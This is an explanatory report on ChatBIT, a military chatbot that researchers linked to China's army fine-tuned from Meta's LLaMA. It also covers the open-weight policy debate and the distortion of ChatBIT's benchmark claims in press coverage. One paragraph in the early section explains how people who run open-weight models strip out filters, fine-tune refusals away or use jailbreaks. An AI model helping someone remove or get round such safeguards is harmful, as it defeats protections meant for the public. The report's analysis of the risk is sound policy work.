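# Chinese military researchers' use of Meta's Llama and the argument over open-weight AI

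## Open-weight models, Llama's licence and the US debate before November 2024

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama, a family of AI language models that the American company Meta lets people download. Three days later Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama too. Members of Congress who favour a hard line against China, and some AI safety campaigners, cited the report as a reason to restrict the release of such models. Others replied that an old, small model had given China's military almost nothing.

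The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Its leading research body is the Academy of Military Science (AMS), founded in 1958 and based in Beijing. In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) named AMS researchers among ChatBIT's six developers.

### What a person who has the weights can do

A language model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it writes in reply to a prompt. During training, a computer runs the model over huge amounts of text and gradually adjusts these numbers until the model gets good at predicting what comes next. A model with 13 billion parameters, the size most relevant to this report, takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a cheap memory stick.

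The developer of a closed model keeps the file of weights on its own servers. Users send prompts and get answers through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it.

Running an open-weight model takes only a suitable computer, owned or rented, and the developer never sees the prompts. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, gave health care and finance as examples of industries that value this privacy. An army has the same reason to value it. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA also noted that such models can work where network connections are poor, which makes them easier to fit into military and intelligence systems.

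A person with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) gives the example of a team that trains Llama 2 on information about colleges to help applicants choose between them. The model's general command of language comes from Meta's original training, which the team gets for free, and the extra data shapes its answers. The same method works with military text. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected that gap to widen.

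Developers commonly train a chat model to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the filters and fine-tune the refusals away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models altered in this way. Users of closed models also find wordings ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusals, but the developer can watch for such attempts and respond. The removal of safeguards matters less in the case of ChatBIT, because Meta released the first LLaMA only as a raw foundation model, with no later training in how to behave in conversation, so its users had few safeguards to remove.

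Once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta cannot see who runs that copy or for what purpose, and it cannot block a user or recall the file. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but anyone who already has one can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. OpenAI, by contrast, told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT, and that keeping the model behind an API had helped it do so. But NTIA also pointed out that those hackers had chosen a closed model although open ones were available.

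The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. Universities and small companies can study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and outsiders can check a developer's safety claims for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both the help to research and commerce and the risk that nobody can recall the weights after release.

### Llama from 2023 to 2024

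Meta at first restricted access to LLaMA. Its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), offered the model in four sizes (7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters) under a noncommercial research licence. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta said this was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

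Llama's main selling point was its small size. Meta's researchers reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times larger. A laboratory in Beijing or anywhere else could therefore do useful work with it without a big computing budget.

The application process lasted about a week. According to Computing's article *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan on 3 March, and the file spread from there through online AI communities. Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and said it stood by its way of sharing models with researchers. It also sent copyright takedown requests to the American hosting companies GitHub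 and Hugging Face. Both removed material, but the requests did not affect copies already on people's own machines.

Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, described an argument that has changed little since. Advocates of open research expected outside scrutiny to expose flaws and push developers into better safeguards, while critics expected bad actors to get hold of the tools. Four months later, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for download in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its licence allowed most commercial use, but companies whose services had more than 700 million users needed separate permission. The first LLaMA also included a 13-billion-parameter model, which is easy to confuse with Llama 2's.

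Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as the 13-billion-parameter models. Meta had trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with at most 1.4 trillion for the first generation. By the time of the Reuters report, the first LLaMA was twenty months old, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 had surpassed it.

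The Llama line ended with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta then mixed open and closed releases for a while. In August 2026, it announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model then on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

### The ban on military use

Under the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, part of Meta's terms for the model, users agree not to use it, or let others use it, for purposes ranging from fraud to unlicensed medical practice. A section on activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm prohibits use for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for anything covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on arms exports. Meta kept the same wording for Llama 3.

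The clause does not mention China or any other country. As written, it barred both the Pentagon and the PLA, so Meta had to make an exception before American defence contractors could use Llama. When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, replied that any PLA use was unauthorised and broke the policy. The policy's wording plainly supports her, though that leaves open what Meta could do about such use.

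Meta can sue someone who breaks the conditions of Llama's licence, but it must first find out about the breach. A copy of Llama on a computer in Beijing sends no data back to Meta, and ChatBIT is publicly known because its makers described it in a paper. Meta also needs a defendant whom a court can compel. An American judge can fine an American company or order it to stop, but cannot enforce an order against a PLA institute with no property or business in the United States, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese court enforcing Meta's terms against China's own armed forces. Even a judgment in Meta's favour would not delete the institute's copy of the model. The developer of a closed model can cut off a user by closing the account, without going to court.

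Pomfret and Pang wrote that Meta has limited ways of enforcing its terms, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, called enforcement a challenge. The AI newsletter Transformer went further on the day of the Reuters report, saying that enforcement is impossible once the weights are freely available. That seems about right for a military laboratory in China, but too strong for a company with customers and assets in the United States, which has something to lose in a lawsuit.

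Outsiders also know little about how developers of either open or closed models enforce their use policies. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reported in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) that all ten of the leading developers they examined published their lists of forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. Meta's policy for Llama 2 ends with a request that readers report violations.

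### Why the label "open source" is in dispute

Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, disagrees. The definition requires a licence to treat all people and groups alike (point 5) and to allow use in every field of activity (point 6). In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation explained that Llama's licence fails both requirements because it restricts commercial use for some users and the acceptable use policy rules out whole areas of work. The organisation opposes such limits because, it argues, nobody can tell in advance what a technology will be good for. It gives the example of Linux, the free operating system, which runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. In a later post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it reached the same conclusion about Llama 3.

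The ban on military use is one reason Llama does not meet the definition, so a licence that met it could not have forbidden the PLA to use the model.

A second objection concerns training data. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, noted that Meta does not disclose what it trained Llama on, although the definition of open-source AI that the Open Source Initiative issued in autumn 2024 calls for that information. He also thought the label could matter for export controls. US export rules can cover open-source encryption software unless its developers publish it without restricting redistribution, and Meta would not want the same reasoning applied to AI. The term "open-weight" avoids this dispute because it means only that the weights can be downloaded.

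### US policy up to the autumn of 2024

In his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, President Biden left open the question of how to treat models with published weights, citing both the benefits to innovation and "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model". The concern was with dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. NTIA interpreted "tens of billions" as at least ten billion. A 13-billion-parameter Llama is just above that minimum, but it is doubtful that such a modest model would have met the rest of the definition.

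The order required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on models with widely available weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report on 30 July, one week after Llama 3.1 came out.

NTIA foresaw the kind of case that Reuters would later report. It warned that "countries of concern" could build American open-weight models into their military and intelligence work, for uses including target recognition, signal jamming, combat simulation and strategic decision-making. It added that some foreign actors were already experimenting. NTIA also saw a conflict with US export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to slow China's development of military AI by limiting its computing power, because a country that can download a finished model does not need the chips to train one.

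But NTIA considered only marginal risk as grounds for restriction, meaning the risk that open weights add to what is there already. That risk had to be greater than the risk from closed models, and greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. It also had to come from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation, because no rule can take those back. By this test, a foreign army's use of an old model is little evidence for restriction unless one can show that the army got something it could not have got elsewhere, or that the next release would give it more.

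NTIA said that the marginal risk from foreign military research was unknown. It did not know how much American models helped the countries doing this research, or how that help compared with what their own laboratories could produce. It believed that many American open-weight models were ahead of most closed models built abroad, which made the danger look larger, though Chinese developers would soon put that belief in doubt. It weighed the risk against a gain in American influence, since foreign companies and governments that build on American models have less reason to build on China's.

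The NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted, then or later. It advised the government to collect evidence, track how far open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. NTIA (2024) summarised this in the title of its fact sheet as monitoring without mandated restrictions. The agency admitted that the plan had a weakness. Most research on what a model can do takes place after its release, so proof of danger may come when the weights are already public.

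Meta remained free to publish Llama's weights. A bill before Congress, the ENFORCE Act, would have let the Commerce Department put export controls on some AI systems. The ChatBIT paper was already in print; Pomfret and Pang date it to June 2024.

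## What Chinese military researchers built with Llama

### The ChatBIT paper

The seven-page paper behind the Reuters story appeared in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of China's National University of Defense Technology. It concerns open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software and means information about foreign forces, weapons and governments from public material such as news sites, journals and social media.

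Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that language models could help the military process a growing volume of open-source intelligence, but that the models "hallucinate", producing false statements in fluent, confident prose. The team considered existing models too unreliable to use directly in military intelligence and built ChatBIT to be more reliable.

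Four of the six researchers work at universities in Beijing. Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and Li Yugang are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Wei Shunping is at Minzu University. The Beijing Institute of Technology is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the arms industry. The other two researchers belong to the AMS, Geng Guotong to its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei to its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology.

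The only funder on the ChatBIT paper's record is the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, which makes research grants for the city (grant number 4212026). The same grant had helped pay for *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2023), which tested how well ChatGPT handled Chinese. That article came out in March 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT paper, so the city had not set the money aside for a military chatbot.

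The name ChatBIT is also older than the military paper, and presumably comes from the initials of the Beijing Institute of Technology. In November 2023 five researchers from its computer science school, including Zhang Huaping and Li Chunjin, published another test of ChatGPT, on eleven Chinese datasets. *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT did well at summaries and reading comprehension but made factual errors when it had to answer questions from memory. The paper ends with a short progress report on "our ChatBIT". That may have been a different model with the same name. If it was an early version of the same model, ChatBIT began as a university chatbot, and the two AMS researchers joined a project already under way.

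### How the team trained it

The team collected about 100,000 records of dialogue on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B to predict the recorded answer to each question. After training on many thousands of records, a model answers new questions in the same style and vocabulary, and with some of the same facts.

*PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) is the fullest account of the ChatBIT paper in English. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, published it on the day of the Reuters report. Cheung cites the paper when he explains low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that needs little computing power, so the team probably used LoRA.

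Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the model calculates with W + BA. A typical matrix in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns, training adjusts only 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% as many. A university laboratory can do this with one or two good graphics processors. The project did not require a military budget or more computing power than a computer science department normally has.

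### Whether 100,000 dialogues is too few

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that the dataset was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and that she wondered what the researchers had really achieved.

Her arithmetic is fine, but the comparison mixes up two stages of training. If each record runs to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, the whole dataset comes to 50 million tokens, one twenty-thousandth of the trillion or so that Meta used to pretrain LLaMA-13B. Pretraining is the model's original training, and ChatBIT inherited the results along with the weights.

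The proper comparison is with other fine-tuning datasets, and by that standard ChatBIT's was of ordinary size. Vicuna-13B, the chatbot against which the Chinese team tested ChatBIT, came from a group of American university researchers called LMSYS. They made it in March 2023 by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, for a few hundred dollars. Meta's own practice points the same way. For the chat version of Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used fewer than 30,000 written examples in the first round of fine-tuning, and found that tens of thousands were enough. (They went on to collect more than a million human judgements about which of two answers was better, a much bigger effort, and the abstract of the ChatBIT paper mentions nothing similar.)

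Pineau's doubt about the result is more convincing than the reason she gave for it. Fine-tuning on this scale can teach a model to answer in Chinese, use the right military terms and repeat facts from the dialogues. It does much less to help the model work through unfamiliar problems, which depends mostly on the model's size and pretraining. ChatBIT was limited mainly because it started from a small model from early 2023, and ten times as many dialogues would not have made it as capable as GPT-4.

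### What the test scores measure

The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on questions of military knowledge. ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. Both BLEU and ROUGE count how many words a model's answer shares with a prepared reference answer. Researchers devised BLEU to grade machine translation and ROUGE to grade summaries, and neither is specifically military, though Cheung calls them military-relevant benchmarks.

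ROUGE-1 is the share of single words in the reference that also appear in the model's answer. ROUGE-2 is the same measure for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. BLEU instead starts with the share of the answer's single words that appear in the reference. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words, then multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. It also lowers the score if the answer is shorter than the reference. All four scores usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100.

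Suppose the question is about the US Army Research Laboratory, and the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Maryland and studies drones." One model's answer places the laboratory in Texas, while another's is entirely correct but worded differently from the reference.

| Model's answer | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory is in Texas and studies drones | No | 87.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 | 50 |
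| It researches unmanned aircraft from a Maryland base | Yes | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

The false answer shares seven of the reference's eight words, five of its seven word pairs, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. The product of these four shares is 1/16, and BLEU takes the fourth root, which is 1/2, or 50 points. The true answer shares only the word "Maryland" and scores almost zero.

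Over a long test, such accidents partly even out, and a model that answers more accurately will tend to share more words with the reference answers. The scores are therefore some evidence that fine-tuning worked. A gain of 3.21 points in ROUGE-1 means that ChatBIT matched about three more words in every hundred of the reference answers. It is harder to judge how much fine-tuning helped, because the abstract gives only the gains and not the scores themselves. A rise of 2.39 points in BLEU would be an improvement of nearly half from a score of 5, but about 6% from a score of 40.

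ChatBIT could also have gained those points without knowing more about military affairs. A model trained on 100,000 military dialogues learns how long such answers usually are, how they begin and which stock terms they use, all of which adds matching words. The effect would be larger if the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, as they often do in such work. Vicuna was also easy to beat. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers complained that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text and too little military material. Vicuna had the same weakness and no extra military training to make up for it.

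Zhang and colleagues concluded from the scores that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but the scores don't establish that. They had set out to reduce hallucination, which word overlap does not measure. An answer can name the wrong place, date or missile and still match the reference answer in all but a word or two. To test for hallucination, someone who knows the subject would have to check each statement in the answers and count the false ones.

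Intelligence work also requires skills that can't be tested by comparing responses with prepared answers. An analyst has to know where a claim came from, how old it is and whether a second source supports it, and often has to say that the evidence is too weak to reach a conclusion. A better trial would have given some analysts ChatBIT and others an ordinary search engine, and compared the reports they wrote.

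Vicuna and ChatBIT both descend from LLaMA, so the test measures what the extra military dialogues added, not what the team gained by using Llama instead of another model. Chinese laboratories had by then published the weights of models of similar or smaller size, including the ChatGLM series from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, but the comparison in the abstract leaves them out. A comparison with those models would be the most useful result for the argument over American open-weight models.

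### The two sample questions

Cheung describes two questions on which the team showed ChatBIT beating Vicuna. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and accurate account of the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna's answer was wrong. Asked to explain "combat power contribution rate and combat effectiveness correlation", measures for evaluating weapons systems, ChatBIT did so in some depth and Vicuna only superficially.

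Both questions are basic ones that a cadet could look up. The US Army describes its research laboratory on a public website, and the terms in the other question come from Chinese military writing, very little of which was presumably used to train Vicuna, an American chatbot. The examples fit the claim that fine-tuning gave ChatBIT some military knowledge that Vicuna lacked. But the researchers chose them, and two good answers are little evidence of how often ChatBIT got things wrong.

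### Whether anyone used it

No public evidence shows that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. Cheung writes that the AMS researchers regarded its performance as a sign that it was ready for question answering, situational analysis and operational support. Pomfret and Pang found that the researchers had not specified whether it was in use. They quoted a passage that lists strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in future, after "technological refinement". Both accounts can be true if the researchers thought the model was good enough to use but nobody had used it yet.

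Other articles in the same issue of the journal discuss whether systems are ready for practical use. *Subject identification of open-source information for defense science and technology frontiers* reports that its model for sorting texts by subject has already had some success in practice. The abstract of the ChatBIT paper contains no such statement. Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), who work at the same AMS centre as Geng, judged in *The impact of multi-modal large language models on open-source audio-visual information research* that models able to handle sound and images were still some way from direct use.

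Silence in a published abstract is weak evidence, since an army has good reasons not to reveal which tools it uses. But Haver (2025) warns in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the American security company Recorded Future, that organisations which develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work. On the evidence available, ChatBIT was a research prototype that modestly outperformed one other small chatbot.

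### Which Llama it was

Press accounts differ on which model the team started from. In one version of the Reuters story, Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was Llama 2 13B, which they said Meta had released in February 2023. But the 13B model released that February was the first LLaMA, and Llama 2 came out in July. The Japan Times (2024) printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B" and omitted the date. In another version, Pomfret and Pang wrote "an earlier Llama 13B", without the 2.

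The base model was almost certainly the first LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues call it LLaMA-13B in both the Chinese and English abstracts, using the capitalization that Meta dropped for the second generation. Haver also gives the model as Llama 13B. The comparison with Vicuna-13B fits too, because the original Vicuna was a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA, and two models with the same starting point make for a cleaner comparison.

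Cheung writes that the 13B model "is based on Llama 2", but the details he gives describe the original LLaMA. He cites its February 2023 research paper and mentions training on one trillion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. Some doubt remains because researchers sometimes use "LLaMA" for the whole family.

The difference affects what the case can prove. Before the first LLaMA leaked in March 2023, only applicants Meta had approved could get it. The Beijing team must have applied successfully, used a leaked copy or got the weights from someone else. The abstract does not give the source. A university laboratory could plausibly have been approved, but by 2024 unauthorised copies had been circulating for a year, and downloading one would have been much easier than applying.

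ChatBIT is therefore a better example of what happens when a company loses control of weights it shared with a limited group than of what happens when it publishes them for everyone. That is still a reason for worry, arguably a greater one, since it suggests that a limited release gives little protection. But a ban on public releases would not have covered Meta's original plan for LLaMA. Better security, or a decision to keep the weights in-house, might have helped.

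Critics of open-weight models can reasonably reply that from July 2023 anyone could download Llama 2, which came in the same size and performed better, and that the team could have switched to it with little extra work. Which of the two models was inside ChatBIT therefore made hardly any practical difference to the PLA. Other Chinese papers, which drew far less attention, do provide evidence about models that Meta deliberately released to the public.

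### Radar jamming

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state company that builds the country's military aircraft, used Llama 2 in a study of electronic warfare. The paper, by Peng Haojie and three others, appeared in the *Journal of Detection & Control* in October 2024. Cheung is the main English-language source on the study. It covers self-defence jamming, in which an aircraft under threat sends out radio signals to confuse the radar tracking it. The pilot or an onboard computer has to choose what kind of signal to send and when, while the enemy radar operator changes settings in response.

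AVIC's researchers divided the job between two programs. Llama 2 chose the general parameters for disrupting the radar at the upper level, while a reinforcement-learning agent at the lower level made quick adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. Such an agent learns by trial and error in a simulator. After each action it receives a number, called a reward, that reflects how well the action worked, and it gradually becomes more likely to choose actions that bring higher rewards.

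An agent that starts with no knowledge wastes much of its training on pointless moves, and a language model trained on text about radar can guide it towards sensible ones. Dividing the work this way also suits the two programs' speeds, since a large language model may need seconds to answer and a small agent can react almost immediately.

In a simulation, the combined system raised the reward by about 25–31%, and the agent took fewer useless actions. This result is more interesting than ChatBIT's because the task has a direct use in combat. But the researchers define the reward themselves, so a 25% rise does not mean that 25% more aircraft would return. A simulated radar also behaves only as its programmers expect, while a real opponent keeps the workings of its radars secret and changes them.

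Cheung reports no flight test and no sign that AVIC has put the system on an aircraft. It is unclear whether an aircraft would need to carry Llama. Pomfret and Pang quote the researchers as using it for "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies", and if Llama is used only for training, the aircraft would need to carry just the small agent.

### Simulated battles

Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer under US sanctions, looked at using Llama 2 for war games. Li Guangyun and two co-authors presented the work at a systems engineering conference in Yunnan in August 2024. It focused on computer-generated forces, which are simulated military units controlled by software so that training exercises do not need hundreds of people to play the enemy. Conventional software follows fixed rules, so trainees can learn to predict its behavior.

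As Cheung describes the proposal, the language model would take in information about terrain, enemy movements and threats, and decide what a simulated force should do. It would also script the behaviour of individual units so that they act together and respond as the situation changes. A diagram in the paper shows a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The method includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

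Cheung reports no measured improvement for this work comparable to AVIC's, and most of his account concerns what such models can or might do. There is no sign that a PLA unit has trained against forces controlled by Llama. Still, this is probably among the easiest of the projects described here to put into practice, because a mistake in a war game does little harm and the simulation can run in an ordinary data centre, without special hardware in the field.

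### Policing in Yueqing

The work closest to actual use was in policing, not the military. Two Chinese articles from the summer of 2024 discuss large language models in police work, one based on the experience of the police force in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. According to Cheung, such a model could extract important details from reports, summarize incidents and sort them by type, and help police decide which to attend to first. It could draw on social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records.

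Cheung discusses this under a heading that describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but his text describes the benefits as theoretical and the methods as under study in Yueqing. Pomfret and Pang go a little further, and report a June paper on how Llama "had been used" for what its authors called intelligence policing. A local trial is plausible because a named police force was involved. Neither account gives the number of officers who used the system, the cases it handled or the results, or shows that it was in regular service.

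Police summaries are a realistic job for a small language model, much more so than command decisions. A ban on military use covers only some of the uses that worry critics of the Chinese government, because software that reads surveillance transcripts can do a good deal of harm outside the military.

### Llama in patent applications

PLA institutes also named Llama in patent applications at about the same time. Haver found one from the National University of Defense Technology, filed in October 2024, for a system that processes satellite images. A user asks for information about a target area, and the system identifies the satellite data needed, prepares it and analyses the area. The applicants refer repeatedly to Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, a version for programming. Both are small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

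A month earlier, the AMS's Systems Engineering Institute had applied for a patent on a cheap way to summarise open-source intelligence that combines a large language model with smaller, faster ones. Its researchers listed Llama and Llama 2 among many possible models, American and Chinese, open and closed. Patent applicants do not need a working product, and they often name as many components as possible so that the patent will cover them all. These documents are therefore good evidence of what PLA engineers had in mind, but they do not reliably show which models the engineers were running.

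Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's two AMS authors, filed an application with colleagues in December 2024, six months after the ChatBIT paper. It covers a method for turning English-language websites into short news briefs in Chinese, again by fine-tuning a general model. The applicants repeat the complaint that such models lack the depth and judgement that military intelligence requires. This time, Haver found Llama listed as one of several suitable models, along with BLOOM, an open-weight model from an international research project, and three Chinese models, ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and one from the company Baichuan.

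## The Reuters report and how its claims changed in repetition

### What Reuters and Jamestown had seen

Pomfret and Pang worked from published Chinese papers and interviews, and cited no leaked documents or sources inside the PLA. The version of their story in Pakistan Today cites three papers, which are the one on ChatBIT, AVIC's radar-jamming study and an article on policing. China's defence ministry did not reply to their questions, and neither did the researchers or their institutions.

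The core of the story is correct, and anyone can check it without relying on Reuters. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues and the journal's record confirm that the work was based on Llama, had a military purpose and had AMS authors.

Pomfret and Pang also acknowledged that they could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power, or whether it was in service. They wrote that the researchers "didn't elaborate on how they defined performance", which was slightly inaccurate, because the abstract names the four word-overlap measures the team used.

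Reuters quoted three people who worked for neither Meta nor the Chinese institutions. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation called the papers the first "substantial evidence" that PLA experts had been "systematically researching" open-weight language models, especially Meta's. John Supple, a Pentagon spokesman, said only that such models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep watching its competitors. William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists collaborate so much with America's. His remark counts against the case for restricting Llama that others soon built on the article, because if Chinese laboratories learn mainly through joint research, withholding weights would block only one of their sources.

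So only Cheung was vouching for what the papers showed, and he published his own analysis the same day in Jamestown's journal *China Brief*. The Reuters report and his article do not independently confirm each other, because both rely on Cheung as their main expert and on at least some of the same papers.

Cheung covered more than Reuters did. His 21 notes cite ten Chinese papers, with authors and titles in Chinese, which makes his article more useful than the Reuters report for anyone who wants to find the papers and check the claims. But it contains small errors. He dates the ChatBIT paper to March 2024, probably because it appeared in the journal's third issue of the year, and he credits Vicuna to Stanford alone, although its makers came from five institutions.

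His broader conclusions go further than his evidence. He calls Llama "a preferred model" for Chinese military and security work, but does not compare the number of projects that used Llama with the number that used a Chinese model. He lists "classified documents" among the material that researchers have used to adapt Llama for military and security purposes, but the source he cites is an article about smart policing. He also concludes that the adapted models "are improving the country's national defense capabilities", which would require some evidence that the armed forces had used one.

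### How Vicuna's 90% became ChatBIT's

The figure that led many readers to believe ChatBIT was about 90% as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, comes from a test of a different chatbot. GPT-4 graded the answers in that test.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post that introduced Vicuna-13B on 30 March, describes the test. LMSYS used GPT-4 to write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role play, coding and rough numerical estimates. Vicuna answered them, as did the original LLaMA, Stanford's Alpaca (another chatbot made from LLaMA), Google's Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT. GPT-4 then compared Vicuna's answer to each question with a rival's and marked both out of ten, so the maximum total was 800.

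| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The bottom row shows where the claim originated. LMSYS reported "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality, and ChatGPT then ran by default on GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor.

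Even as a comparison with ChatGPT, the percentage means little. Vicuna averaged 8.0 marks out of ten and ChatGPT 8.7. But even the raw LLaMA, which had no training in conversation, averaged 6.4, so GPT-4 marked generously, which narrowed the gap between good and bad models. Vicuna's total also varied between 638 and 704 depending on which model's answers GPT-4 graded alongside it. LMSYS put an asterisk next to the 90% in its title, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

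Cheung cites this post, but writes that Vicuna "allegedly achieved roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance". The figure actually compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was the evaluator. The mistake is easy to make because the post's title mentions both models, and his "allegedly" at least signals some doubt.

The Reuters article omits the doubt and refers to several rivals instead of one. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed "some other AI models that were roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4". They probably got the figure from Cheung, whose article has the same mistake and the same "roughly", though the body of the Chinese paper may have described Vicuna in similar terms. The abstract mentions neither GPT-4 nor a percentage. Reuters changed its description of the Llama model between versions of the story, but this sentence is the same in all three.

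Reuters still attributed the 90% figure to ChatBIT's rivals. That figure and ChatBIT's win over them come from different tests, so together they don't show that ChatBIT is better than 90%, though a reader could easily infer it. GPT-4 graded Vicuna's answers to general questions, while ChatBIT beat Vicuna at matching the wording of reference answers to military questions.

Later in November the figure became ChatBIT's own. The Center for AI Safety is an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44*, its staff wrote that the Chinese researchers "claim their system performs at approximately 90%" of GPT-4's capability, and added that the researchers "didn't specify how this was measured". Reuters's slightly inaccurate caveat had now attached itself to a claim that Reuters never reported. The result makes the Chinese team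 look evasive about a score that, as far as the abstract and Cheung's account show, it never claimed. Both name only Vicuna as ChatBIT's opponent. (The newsletter's policy argument, that developers should not publish the weights of militarily useful models, does not depend on the number.)

Other writers supplied the missing measurement. Pastor, in *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes*, presented the figure as a test result, with ChatBIT "achieving about 90% of GPT-4's capabilities". TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* presented it as a target that the researchers set in "follow-up academic papers". Reuters had mentioned no follow-up papers, and the other two papers it cited deal with jamming and policing. TechRadar also described the Reuters investigation as "another layer of support" for the claims about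 ChatBIT, although Reuters had broken the news. TechRadar credited its article to another technology site, Tom's Hardware, and had apparently mistaken that site's account and the Reuters report for independent sources.

Some outlets repeated Reuters' sentence accurately. EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024), published the same day as the Reuters story, applied the 90% figure to the rival models. Four days later, Meyer quoted Reuters word for word in Fortune and remarked that it was not clear what "capable" meant, a problem he could notice without reading Chinese or finding the LMSYS post.

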